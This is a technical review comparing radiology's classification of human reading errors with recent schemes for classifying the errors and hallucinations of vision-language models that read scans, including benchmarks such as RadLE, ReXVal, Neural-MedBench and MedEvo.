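# Classifying the hallucinations of multimodal models with radiology's taxonomy of reading errors

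## How radiologists classify reading errors, and how a vision-language model reads a scan

Radiologists diagnose disease from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, and they misread some of them. Since the 1940s they have counted these errors and sorted them into types, such as missing an abnormality, mistaking a harmless feature for a dangerous one, and overlooking a second abnormality after finding the first.

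A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train VLMs to answer questions about scans and to draft reports for a radiologist to edit and sign. Like radiologists, these models miss abnormalities and overstate them, and they sometimes describe things that nothing in the image prompted. Writers on machine learning often call several of these failures "hallucination". Radiology has more precise terms, but radiologists devised them for human readers, who move their eyes over an image and lose attention as they tire. A model can produce the same wrong sentence through a quite different process.

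### What a radiologist does with a study

A radiologist reads a study (all the images from one examination) and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. The report consists largely of findings, each of which is one observation about an image, such as a collapsed lung or a nodule, stated as present or absent. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides the work into four steps: detection (something here may matter), recognition (it is pathological), discrimination (it is a lesion of this type) and diagnosis. The later steps depend on detection, because radiologists can't apply their medical knowledge to a lesion they haven't noticed.

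Radiologists rely on the patient's history and earlier scans as well as the current images. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024), in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, give the example of a shadow in the lung of a coughing patient with known cancer. The shadow could be a metastasis or an inflammation, and the radiologist can't tell which from the image alone.

Radiologists most commonly divide reading errors into perceptual and cognitive errors. In a perceptual error, the radiologist fails to identify an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In a cognitive error, the radiologist identifies it but misjudges what it means. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*,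 found similar proportions in one hospital's brain and spine imaging. Of 254 errors, 190 (74.8%) were perceptual and 64 (25.2%) were interpretive. The perceptual errors came later in the shift than the interpretive ones (at about the 24th case, compared with the 18th) and on shifts with faster reading (6.0 cases an hour, compared with 5.0). A model does not work shifts, so these factors cannot explain its errors.

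The split between perceptual and interpretive errors is imprecise. A radiologist who doesn't report a lesion may never have looked at it, or may have looked and dismissed it. Researchers can separate search, recognition and decision errors with eye-tracking equipment, but clinics don't track eye movements, so the field usually calls every omission perceptual, as Waite and colleagues note. Over-calls, in which a radiologist takes a normal feature for an abnormality, have no category of their own. Patel and colleagues group them with wrong diagnoses as errors of interpretation.

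Radiologists reserve "error" for cases with no room for legitimate dispute and use "discrepancy" for reasonable differences of opinion. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a 13-year-old boy who kept pigeons and had hazy nodules in his lungs. One radiologist favoured an allergic lung disease, while another pointed to a widened pulmonary artery and favoured a disease of the small lung veins. Both had good arguments, and the report mentioned both diagnoses. The reference reading (the expert reading or confirming test used to judge an output) is therefore itself a source of error. Brady cites a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the earlier reports. Their rate of major disagreement was 26% with colleagues and 32%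 with their own earlier readings.

### From Garland to Kim and Mansfield

Leo Henry Garland, a California radiologist, began publishing on reading errors in 1949. He found that experienced radiologists missed important findings in about 30% of the chest radiographs that contained disease, according to *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. Brady puts the everyday error rate at only 3–5% of studies. Garland explained how both figures can be true. If a reader of 10 abnormal and 90 normal films misses disease in three of the abnormal ones and reports it in two of the normal ones, the reader has made errors on 5% of all the films but missed 30% of the abnormal ones. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), a review of the epidemiology of error in radiology, finds no apparent change in the overall prevalence of error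 since the 1960s.

Garland's figures show how often radiologists err. Modern work on the kinds of error began in 1992, when Renfrew and co-authors classified 182 cases from the problem case conferences of a US teaching hospital. They counted 126 perceptual errors (64 false negatives, 15 false positives and 47 misclassifications) and 56 mishaps (38 complications and 18 failures of communication). Their "perceptual" category is wider than the later one because it includes findings that the radiologist saw but misclassified. Only the 64 false negatives meet the later definition, and they make up 51% of the 126, below the usual 60–80%.

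Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, extended the scheme to twelve categories, and their version is now the most widely used. They studied 656 examinations with a delayed diagnosis, which a US Army medical centre had collected between July 2002 and January 2010. Two radiologists reviewed each case, classified it by consensus, and found 1,269 errors in total. (An earlier conference version, covered in AuntMinnie's *one third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*, had 1,279.) In 196 of the cases (30%), radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination.

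The table lists the twelve categories with the type numbers that much of the literature uses. The shares of cases come from *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024). The shares of errors come from Iannessi and colleagues, except in the last two rows, where the figure for poor communication comes from Brady and the figure for complications follows from the share of cases.

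| Type | Category | Definition | % of cases | % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under-reading | A visible abnormality goes unreported | 82 | 42 |
| 10 | Satisfaction of search | The reader finds one abnormality and misses another | 44 | 22 |
| 2 | Faulty reasoning | The reader sees an abnormal finding and attributes it to the wrong cause | 17 | 9 |
| 9 | Location | The reader misses a finding outside the area under scrutiny, often at the image's edge | 14 | 7 |
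| 12 | Satisfaction of report | The reader relies too heavily on an earlier report | 12 | 6 |
| 7 | Prior examination | The reader does not consult earlier studies or reports | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | Lack of knowledge | The reader sees the finding but does not know enough to interpret it | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | Technique | Limits of the examination hide the finding | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | History | A wrong or incomplete clinical history misleads the reader | 3 | 2 |
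| 1 | Over-reading (complacency) | The reader gives a real finding more significance than it deserves | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | Complication | An invasive radiological procedure harms the patient | 1 | about 0.5 |
| 5 | Poor communication | A correct reading fails to reach the clinician | about 0 | 0.08 |

The reviews disagree about the definition of type 1, complacency. Sorantin and colleagues, and Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024) in *Errors in Radiology*, describe it as attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which makes it very hard to tell from faulty reasoning. Onder and colleagues define it as giving a finding more clinical value than it deserves. Only this last definition describes a separate kind of error, and the table uses it.

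### Two shares for the same category

The figures for under-reading, 82% in one review and 42% in another, describe the same data with different denominators.

There were 1,269 errors in 656 cases, or 1.93 per case. If the first column shows the share of cases with each type of error, and one case can have several, the column should add up to roughly 193%. It adds up to 196%. The second column adds up to about 100%, as shares of errors should. Converting one into the other also works:

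$$0.82 \times 656 \approx 538 \text{ cases}, \qquad \frac{538}{1269} \approx 42\%$$

The same calculation for satisfaction of search gives 289 cases and 22.7% of errors, against a published 22%, and every other row agrees to within a percentage point. So under-reading occurred in 82% of the cases and made up 42% of the errors. (A different 82% is probably a slip. Sorantin and colleagues also give it as radiography's share of the errors, whereas 354 of the 656 missed diagnoses, or 54%, were on radiographs by AuntMinnie's count.)

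A single missed finding can count as more than one error. Medality's recorded lecture *Research and Classification of Errors* discusses one of Kim and Mansfield's own cases, a CT scan for kidney stones on which the radiologist missed a tumour in the muscle beside the spine. The case counts as type 4, because the radiologist missed the tumour, and also as type 9, because the tumour lay away from where one looks for stones. Such double labelling cannot be rare, because if 82% of cases involved under-reading and 44% involved satisfaction of search, at least 26% involved both. The 1,269 "errors" are better understood as labels, with an average of about two per case.

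This affects how far we can trust a common reading of the data. Waite and colleagues report that 42% of the errors were misses without an identifiable cause (under-reading) and another 42% were misses with one. The second figure is the sum of satisfaction of search, location, satisfaction of report, prior examination and history (22 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 2). It is correct as a count of labels, and it means that 84% of all labels describe a miss. But if many misses have both an under-reading label and a causal label, far fewer than half the misses went unexplained.

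The double labels arise because the scheme mixes outcomes with causes. "Under-reading" is an outcome that anyone can verify by comparing the report with the image. "Satisfaction of search" is a supposed reason for that outcome, which the two reviewers inferred afterwards from the films and reports. Iannessi and colleagues object that the scheme does not follow the order in which causes act, and regroup it by stage: collecting data, analysing it (detection, then characterisation) and communicating the result. By their grouping, detection accounts for 70% of errors and characterisation for 13%. The outcome labels are easier to apply to a model than the causal ones, which require separate evidence of how the model went wrong.

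### Why delayed diagnoses are mostly misses

The 1% share for over-reading mostly reflects how cases were selected, rather than how rarely radiologists over-read. A case qualified if a first reading failed to give a diagnosis that a later reading gave, which seldom happens with an over-call. For example, a radiologist might report a lung nodule where there is only a rib crossing a vessel. If a CT scan then comes back clear, the patient has had a fright and an unnecessary test, but no diagnosis was delayed, so the case would not qualify.

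Collection was also haphazard. According to Medality's lecture, staff added a case to the file whenever they became aware of one. Other hospitals' files have the same weakness. In *Evidence-based anatomical review areas derived from systematic analysis of cases*, Chin, Weir-McCall and colleagues (2017) analysed 561 errors from a Scottish hospital's discrepancy meetings. They concede that many errors never come to light and that the decision to refer one is subjective. Patel and colleagues collected their 254 errors while the department read about 75,000 scans, a rate of under 0.5%. The everyday rate is 3–5%, though Patel and colleagues kept only errors that could have changed a patient's treatment.

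The share of over-calls depends heavily on the study's method. In Chin and colleagues' meetings, false positives made up between 2.5% and 8% of the observational errors, depending on the part of the body. In Renfrew's conferences they made up 15 of 126, or 12%. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *Correction*, give revised figures for a study that instead checked the original reports of 1,006 normal and abnormal radiographs of the limbs, shoulder and pelvis. It found 67 missed findings and 32 over-called ones, so over-calls made up about a third of the errors. Bone radiographs may be unusual in this respect, but a gap between 1% and 32% is too wide for anatomy alone to explain.

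People who test a VLM normally score every output against a reference reading, as Huhtanen's group did, so they will find over-calls that would never appear in a file of delayed diagnoses. Comparing their counts with Kim and Mansfield's percentages would make almost any model look prone to over-calling, even one that erred exactly as radiologists do.

### How a vision-language model turns an image into text

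Most VLMs have an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains in the context of the other patches. The connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The model also splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector.

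From this combined sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, often the most probable. The software adds that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the model produces a token that ends the answer. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole is a product of single steps:

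$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, \text{image, question})$$

This loop does not require the model to detect, recognise and diagnose in that order. The model may do something similar internally, but the report does not show whether it did. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text written before or with the answer. The trace is also output, generated by the same loop one token at a time, so it does not necessarily record how the model processed the image.

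The formula also shows why fluent text can depend only weakly on the image. Each token depends on the image, the question and the words so far, and those words alone often predict the next one very well. Much of a radiology report is stock phrasing. After "no pleural effusion or", the next word is almost certainly "pneumothorax" (air around the lung), regardless of the patient. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actual next word, and much of that reward can come from learning the regularities of report language without using the image.

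Bayes' rule makes the effect easier to see. Iannessi and colleagues use it for the human reader: the plausibility of a diagnosis is proportional to how well it explains the image, times how likely it was beforehand. The same bookkeeping works for a model's choice between "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", if the wording so far supplies the prior odds:

$$\text{odds given image and text} = \text{odds given text alone} \times \text{strength of the image evidence}$$

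In an invented example, 5 in 100 reports mention a pneumothorax, so the odds from text alone are 1 to 19. If the image evidence favours a pneumothorax tenfold, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, and a model that picks the more likely wording still writes "no pneumothorax". If a user instead asks how large the pneumothorax is, the text alone may give odds of 9 to 1 in favour, because people rarely ask that unless there is one. Even if the image evidence points against it fivefold, the odds are still 9 to 5, and the model supplies a size. Weak use of the image thus produces a miss under one prompt and an invention under another. This calculation only describes how the model's answers behave when the text is strong and the image signal weak; the network does not carry it out as a separate step.

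Radiologists rely on prior expectations too. Among Chin and colleagues' bone and muscle cases, 12 of 19 misclassifications were harmless lesions mistaken for metastases in patients with known cancer. Models differ from radiologists in how much they rely on expectations, and the difference can be extreme, because a model can write a complete and confident report that hardly depends on the image. Reading the report will not reveal this, but an image swap test can. The tester keeps the question fixed and replaces the image. If the answer stays the same when it should change, it did not come from the image.

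Two other features further weaken the link between the image and what the model writes. First, many encoders shrink the image. If a chest radiograph 43 centimetres tall is reduced to 448 pixels, each pixel covers about a millimetre, so a 5-millimetre nodule is about five pixels wide and can be lost within a single patch. Newer designs reduce this loss by taking larger images or processing them in tiles. Second, radiologists constantly compare a scan with the previous one, so a model trained on their reports may write "unchanged" when it has received only one image.

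### What counts as a hallucination

Papers use the word "hallucination" in at least three ways. The broadest covers a model's errors in medicine generally. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) comes close to this use. It applies the term to the systematic errors of language models, by analogy with the cognitive biases of clinicians, and offers a taxonomy of medical misinformation. In a narrower use, the standard is medical knowledge. In *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (2024), which deals with text models, a factual hallucination is false or fabricated information that contradicts established facts, such as a recommendation for a drug that does not exist. In the third use, the standard is the model's input, so a statement about an image is a hallucination if the image does not support it.

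Checking a statement against medical knowledge and checking it against the image can give opposite results. "There is a small left pleural effusion" contradicts no medical fact, since many people have one, but it is a hallucination if this patient's radiograph shows none. "A pleural effusion is air around the lung" is medically false, because an effusion is fluid, but it makes no claim about any particular image. A model that reads scans has to be judged against the image.

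Whether omissions count as hallucinations is also disputed. Under the broadest definition they can, since leaving out a fracture is an error. Some schemes for checking reports also group omissions with insertions. *RadCoT*, a framework for finding errors in radiology reports, has a single category for findings that a report leaves out and findings that it wrongly includes, such as a uterus in a man's abdominal CT. That may be good enough for proofreading, but it loses too much information to describe a model's errors. If one model inserts ten abnormalities in a hundred reports and another omits ten, they have the same combined error count, even though insertions can lead to unnecessary tests for healthy people and omissions can lead to sick people being sent home.

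In the rest of this report, "hallucination" means a statement about an image that the image does not support. Omissions count separately, as under-reading. An unsupported report of an abnormality is either over-reading, which gives something in the image more significance than it deserves, or fabrication, in which nothing in the image prompted the finding.

Two borderline cases need a rule before errors are counted. If a report states "no pneumothorax" and the image shows one, the report both makes an unsupported claim and misses an abnormality. This counts as one error, under-reading, because it affects the patient in the same way as a miss. If a model given only one image writes that a nodule is "unchanged since the previous examination", the sentence is a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the image could support it.

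## Choosing an error scheme: the adaptations made for models so far

Since 2023 several research groups have drawn up error categories for medical VLMs. One group started from Kim and Mansfield's twelve categories, and others built their own. In some schemes the coder compares the finished report with a reference, while in others the coder goes through the model's reasoning trace to find the step that went wrong.

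### Radiology's Last Exam

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) adapted Kim and Mansfield's scheme to models. They tested five general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases and then examined the reasoning traces. Radiologists and residents from several institutions contributed the cases, and two radiologists selected 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 radiograph cases. Each case had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that could be made from the image alone. The models were instructed to give the diagnosis on one line, without explanation. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

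Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). More computation hardly helped GPT-5. Through its API, it scored 25% at the lowest reasoning setting and 26% at the highest, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

The trainees' 45% does not fit the paper's other figures. By type of scan, trainees averaged 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, and an overall average cannot be lower than all three. Weighting them by the number of cases gives

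$$\frac{24 \times 0.57 + 13 \times 0.58 + 13 \times 0.53}{50} \approx 0.56$$

The same calculation for GPT-5 gives the expected 30%. Either the 45% or the breakdown must be wrong, which matters for any later claim that a model has overtaken trainees.

For the error analysis, radiologists and cognitive psychologists developed the categories below over several rounds of review. A coder adds a bias modifier to an error to suggest why it happened.

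| Group | Category | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Under-detection | The trace leaves out a visible abnormality |
| Perceptual | Over-detection | The trace confidently describes an abnormality that the image does not support |
| Perceptual | Mislocalisation | The trace puts a real abnormality in the wrong place |
| Interpretive | Misinterpretation or misattribution | The model links a correctly described finding to the wrong disease |
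| Interpretive | Incomplete reasoning or premature closure | The model accepts a diagnosis without properly considering others |
| Communication | Findings-summary discordance | The final diagnosis contradicts the findings in the trace |
| Bias modifier | Confirmation or anchoring | The model returns to its first idea despite contrary findings |
| Bias modifier | Availability | The model favours diagnoses that are probably common in its training data |
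| Bias modifier | Inattentional | The model neglects a relevant part of the image |
| Bias modifier | Framing | The wording of the prompt steers the answer |

Datta and colleagues illustrate the categories with GPT-5's traces. One patient had a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it and reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal. It then diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. The case counts as both under-detection and over-detection, and anyone with the image and a reference reading can verify both labels.

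The other labels are harder to verify. On an abnormal chest film, GPT-5's reasoning trace listed a slender heart, low diaphragms and over-inflated lungs, but the model's final answer was a normal chest radiograph. Datta and colleagues call this a communication error, which implies that the model read the film correctly and then reported it wrongly. The trace is also consistent with an error of interpretation, in which the model discounted the signs because a thin, healthy person who breathes in deeply can have a similar film.

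One patient had two tarsal coalitions (abnormal bridges between bones of the foot). GPT-5 described both in its trace but gave only one in its answer. The researchers class this as a framing effect because the prompt demanded a single diagnosis. They could have tested that explanation by rerunning the case with a prompt that allowed several diagnoses. Without such a test, the omission they labeled a framing effect may just be GPT-5 following instructions.

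The study states that under-detection is prevalent but gives no counts for any category. It also does not report how many traces the coders read or how often they agreed. Its reliability figures measure only how consistently each model scored when the researchers repeated the same cases.

The traces are also weak evidence. They came from consumer chat interfaces, which usually show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. A trace can also be inconsistent. On a brain MRI showing a Dandy-Walker malformation (a defect of the cerebellum with a large cyst), GPT-5 first wrote that an arrow pointed to a nodule in the cyst wall. Later in the same trace, it ruled out a nodule and settled on a different kind of cyst. A coder would record over-detection if they used only the first statement, but not if they used only the final position.

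Finally, the models received one image file per case, with no clinical history or earlier scans. GPT-5 made up some history anyway. In a case of Spigelian hernia (a hernia through the side of the abdominal wall), it wrote that the patient had previously had an intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into another, and had been diagnosed with Crohn's disease. The table has no category for this error.

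### Later scores on the same benchmark

The 30% figure is long out of date. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test on the same 50 cases in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in one run through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The claim in the title depends on a trainee score of 45%. If the trainees in fact averaged 56%, Gemini scored below them in the web run and about the same on average in the API runs.

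The update also shows that errors can be mislabeled when categories lack precise boundaries. Datta and colleagues list premature closure among GPT-5's faults in a case of appendicitis that it misdiagnosed. But they also describe a trace in which the model debates at length between two kinds of intussusception, shifts to Crohn's disease, then reluctantly returns to intussusception. The model considered several diagnoses before choosing the wrong one, so its error was not premature closure.

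A second version of the benchmark followed in 2026 and tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, models now rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. These scores can't be compared with the first version's percentages.

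Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from confident wrong answers. The Decoder notes that open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Kim and Mansfield's scheme does not record confidence, though a reviewer would treat a hesitant error differently from a confident one. The research group has promised an error taxonomy for the new version. Until it appears, the GPT-5 examples show only that certain errors occur, not how often current models make them.

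### Schemes that compare reports

ReXVal, a dataset from 2023, leaves reasoning out altogether. Six radiologists compared candidate chest X-ray reports with the original radiologists' reports and counted six kinds of discrepancy:

- a finding that the original report does not support
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the original report does not make
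- a missing comparison

They also marked each discrepancy as clinically significant or insignificant.

These categories require no theory of how the model works, and they apply equally to a model that produces no trace. Their weakness is that the reference, the original radiologist's report, can be incomplete. If the radiologist overlooked a small effusion and the candidate report mentions it, the coder records a false finding even though the image supports it, so the count of false findings can include some that are not hallucinations.

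Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, put more weight on harm. They defined 12 types of error in radiology reports and worked with physicians to rate each type's clinical risk as low, medium or high. They applied the scheme to three models (DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent) on 685 chest X-ray cases with expert annotations. A single risk-weighted score, CREST, combines the results. Rating risk by type of error separates trivial errors from dangerous ones, but the danger also depends on the patient. Leaving out a hardened aorta matters little in a report on an 85-year-old with a cough but more in a report on a 40-year-old.

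### Schemes that look for the faulty step

*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents Neural-MedBench, a benchmark of 120 neurology cases that combine scans with patient records and clinical notes. Neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers into five categories. Reasoning failures, in which the model identified the key findings but did not reach the right diagnosis, made up 51%, and perceptual failures made up 27%. Knowledge gaps, grounding errors and visual hallucinations made up the other 22%.

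Between 60% and 80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, so on these figures models seem to fail in the opposite way. The benchmark's design explains at least part of the difference. Jing and colleagues used baseline models to remove trivial cases, which probably left more of the cases that are hard to reason about. A model can also pick up a key finding from the written notes without ever detecting it in the scan, and a coder who sees the finding in the answer will then record a reasoning failure. Repeating these cases with the images swapped would show how many of the 51 are reasoning failures.

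Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, released information in stages. They turned 1,089 published case reports into dialogues of about five rounds each and called the collection ClinMM-Bench. They describe five types of failure, with one example of each and no counts:

- **Information synthesis failure.** A model overlooked a shrinking lung lesion and a biopsy result, and diagnosed cancer on the strength of earlier findings.
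- **Knowledge mapping error.** A model recognised the key facts in a case of tick-borne encephalitis and attached them to a different brain disease.
- **Perception error.** A model took gas in the colon for gas in the gallbladder, and diagnosed a dangerous infection.
- **Premature closure.** A model continued to favour melanoma under a nail after later tests pointed to a benign tumour.
- **Visual hallucination.** A model described parasitic cysts in a brain scan that showed a malformed blood vessel and a bleed.

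The staged format gives much better evidence of premature closure than a single image can. In RadLE, the evidence was a GPT-5 trace that settled on one part of the brainstem and included a statement that no further explanation was necessary. In the nail case, the diagnosis stayed the same after contrary evidence was introduced, and readers can check this from the answers alone.

None of the five types covers omissions. Yang and colleagues measure those separately, as the share of facts in the reference reasoning that also appear in the model's reasoning. GPT-5 had the best result, 60%. Their hallucination score is the share of a model's statements that the reference reasoning does not support, so a correct observation missing from the published case would raise the score.

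The most detailed codebook is in *MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a training method that uses error labels to help a model repair its own failed answers. The codebook has four families of error, each with five subtypes. The families are visual misreading, reasoning error, wrong differential (an error in the list of diagnoses that could explain the findings) and knowledge gap.

MedEvo also has rules for borderline cases. A visible finding that the model never describes is labelled "missed finding", while one it describes and then ignores is labelled "omitted evidence". The earliest error that affected the outcome becomes the primary label, and only primary labels count toward the totals. Under these rules, the abnormal chest film would no longer be in the communication category, because GPT-5 described the over-inflated lungs and then disregarded them. The rules would also prevent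 the double labelling that gave Kim and Mansfield about two "errors" per case.

Wang and colleagues' MedEvo reports that a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, had error rates before training of 14.1% for visual misreading, 12.5% for reasoning, 5.4% for the differential and 2.2% for knowledge. These are 41%, 37%, 16% and 6% of the total. Visual misreading is the largest family here, whereas reasoning failures outnumbered perceptual ones almost two to one in Neural-MedBench. Much of this apparent disagreement may come from how the two schemes group the same errors. Neural-MedBench has no separate category for the differential, and MedEvo's reasoning and differential families together make up 52%, close to Neural-MedBench's 51% for reasoning. MedEvo also counts hallucinations as visual misreading, while Neural-MedBench counts them separately.

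That agreement is weak evidence. Only 1,509 of MedEvo's 5,000 questions concern radiology, and 1,245 concern recordings such as electrocardiograms. The four rates add up to 34.2%, but the model got only about 32% of the questions wrong, so the rates cannot come from giving each wrong answer one primary label. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

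Another model, GPT-5.6-sol, assigned the labels without access to the correct answers. It can label a finding as missed only if it detects the finding itself, so findings that both models miss go unlabeled. Human reviewers checked a sample of the repairs, but their checklist did not include the error types. Hints based on the error type led to successful repairs in 71.8% of cases, compared with 64.5% for a generic hint, which gives the labels some indirect support. But the error-type hints were also more specific, which alone might explain the gain.

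### Where the human categories went

The table compares Kim and Mansfield's twelve categories with five of these schemes. The numbers in brackets are Kim and Mansfield's type numbers. The table omits Guan and colleagues' scheme, whose main addition is grading risk, which Kim and Mansfield did not attempt. A dash means that the scheme has no category of its own for the error. The last five rows list errors that appear only in the model schemes.

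| Error | RadLE | ReXVal | Neural-MedBench | ClinMM-Bench | MedEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading (4) | Under-detection | Missing finding | Perceptual failure | – | Missed finding |
| Satisfaction of search (10) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Faulty reasoning (2) | Misinterpretation; premature closure | – | Reasoning failure | Information synthesis failure; knowledge mapping error; premature closure | Reasoning and differential families |
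| Location (9) | Inattentional bias | – | – | – | – |
| Satisfaction of report (12) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prior examination (7) | – | Missing comparison, in part | – | – | – |
| Lack of knowledge (3) | – | – | Knowledge gap | – | Knowledge family |
| Technique (6) | – | – | – | – | – |
| History (8) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Over-reading (1) | Over-detection, in part | Wrong severity, in part | – | Perception error, in part | Hallucinated or misidentified finding, in part |
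| Complication (11) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Poor communication (5) | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Fabrication* | Over-detection | False finding | Visual hallucination | Visual hallucination | Hallucinated or misidentified finding |
| *Real finding, wrong place* | Mislocalisation | Wrong location | – | – | Anatomy or laterality error |
| *Invented history or comparison* | – | Unsupported comparison | – | – | – |
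| *Conclusion contradicts the model's own findings* | Findings-summary discordance | – | – | – | Omitted or conflicting evidence |
| *Wrong type or phase of scan* | – | – | – | – | Modality, sequence or phase error |

Radiology's categories of under-reading and faulty reasoning transfer well to models. Over-reading transfers only in part, because RadLE and MedEvo put it in the same category as fabrication, so the two can't be distinguished in their counts.

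Matching categories by name can be misleading. Kim and Mansfield use "location" for a kind of miss, while ReXVal uses it for a finding that the report puts in the wrong place. A model that reports a left-sided effusion on the right has made only the ReXVal error. The name "knowledge mapping error" is similarly misleading. In the encephalitis case, the model recognised the facts but drew the wrong conclusion, which Kim and Mansfield would call faulty reasoning.

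Many of the dashes mark errors that RadLE could not detect. Its models had no earlier reports, earlier scans or clinical history to misuse, and its selection rule excluded cases in which the limits of the examination hid the diagnosis. The four corresponding error categories (types 12, 7, 8 and 6) accounted for 15% of Kim and Mansfield's labels. Satisfaction of search accounted for another 22%, and it cannot appear in an answer limited to one diagnosis. RadLE therefore could not observe categories that made up more than a third of the human labels, so their absence from its results is no evidence that models avoid these errors.

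Neural-MedBench and ClinMM-Bench supply a clinical history, so a tester could adapt them to test whether a false history misleads the model. If the model overlooked a second abnormality, ReXVal would record it only as a missing finding. The complications category does not apply because a VLM that reads images does not perform procedures.

Radiologists also sometimes name the wrong side, although Kim and Mansfield had no separate category for that error. Invented patient history is more distinctive of models, and of these five schemes only ReXVal covers any of it, as unsupported comparisons. MedEvo rejects repaired answers that introduce a history absent from the input, but has no code for counting them. Anyone who adopts a scheme other than ReXVal should add a category for invented history.

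### Outputs, causes or harm

The choice of scheme depends on what the results are for. A hospital that wants to compare two models, or to tell its radiologists what to look for in draft reports, needs a scheme that describes outputs. ReXVal's categories are a good starting point if the coders use the image and a reference reading instead of the original report alone. Different coders can then check one another's work, and the categories will still work if a later model's reasoning isn't visible.

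Developers also need to know what caused an error, because the same omission can require different fixes. Higher resolution may help if the image encoder loses a small nodule, but not if the model detects the nodule and then leaves it out of the report. The MedEvo codebook is the best source of causal categories, mainly because of its boundary rules. A plausible trace is not enough to justify a causal label, so the tester should change the supposed cause and see whether the error disappears. In the tarsal coalition case, for example, the tester could use a prompt that allows two diagnoses.

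For a decision about whether to use a model at all, harm matters most. A simple harm score multiplies the number of errors at each risk level, $n_k$, by a weight, $w_k$, and adds up the results:

$$H = \sum_k w_k n_k$$

Suppose a low-risk error has a weight of 1 and a high-risk error a weight of 10. A model that makes ten trivial insertions and a model that misses one collapsed lung both score 10, although checking their output involves very different work. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and changing them can change which model looks safer.

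For most purposes the best plan is to record outputs finding by finding, grade how severe each error is for that patient, and add a cause only where a test supports it. A team can calculate a harm score from those records, and recalculate it if clinicians dispute the weights, but it cannot identify the model's individual errors from the score alone.

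## Missed findings: telling a failure to see from a failure to report

Counting the findings a report omits doesn't explain why they are missing. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody separated radiologists' search, recognition and decision errors by recording where they looked. A VLM has no eye movements to record, so testers need other evidence to draw the same distinctions.

### Nodules that radiologists looked at and still missed

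In the 1978 study, researchers tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest films for lung nodules, then classified each missed nodule by how long the reader's gaze had rested near it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019), "near" meant within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 centimetres on a film 60 centimetres away.

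- **Search error** (30% of misses): the reader's gaze never came near the nodule.
- **Recognition error** (25%): it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds.
- **Decision error** (45%): it rested there for longer, and the reader still did not report a nodule.

The readers had therefore looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. Searching the film more thoroughly would not have helped with those.

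The line between recognition and decision errors is a convention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at about half a second, while Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, used one second. They asked 40 people, from novices to consultant radiologists, to find 28 nodules in 30 chest images. The ten experts had 280 chances between them and missed 77. Of those misses, 13 were search errors (17%), 37 were recognition errors (48%) and 27 were decision errors (35%). Recognition errors outnumbered decision errors, the reverse of the 1978 result, but the longer cut-off alone would shift the figures in that direction.

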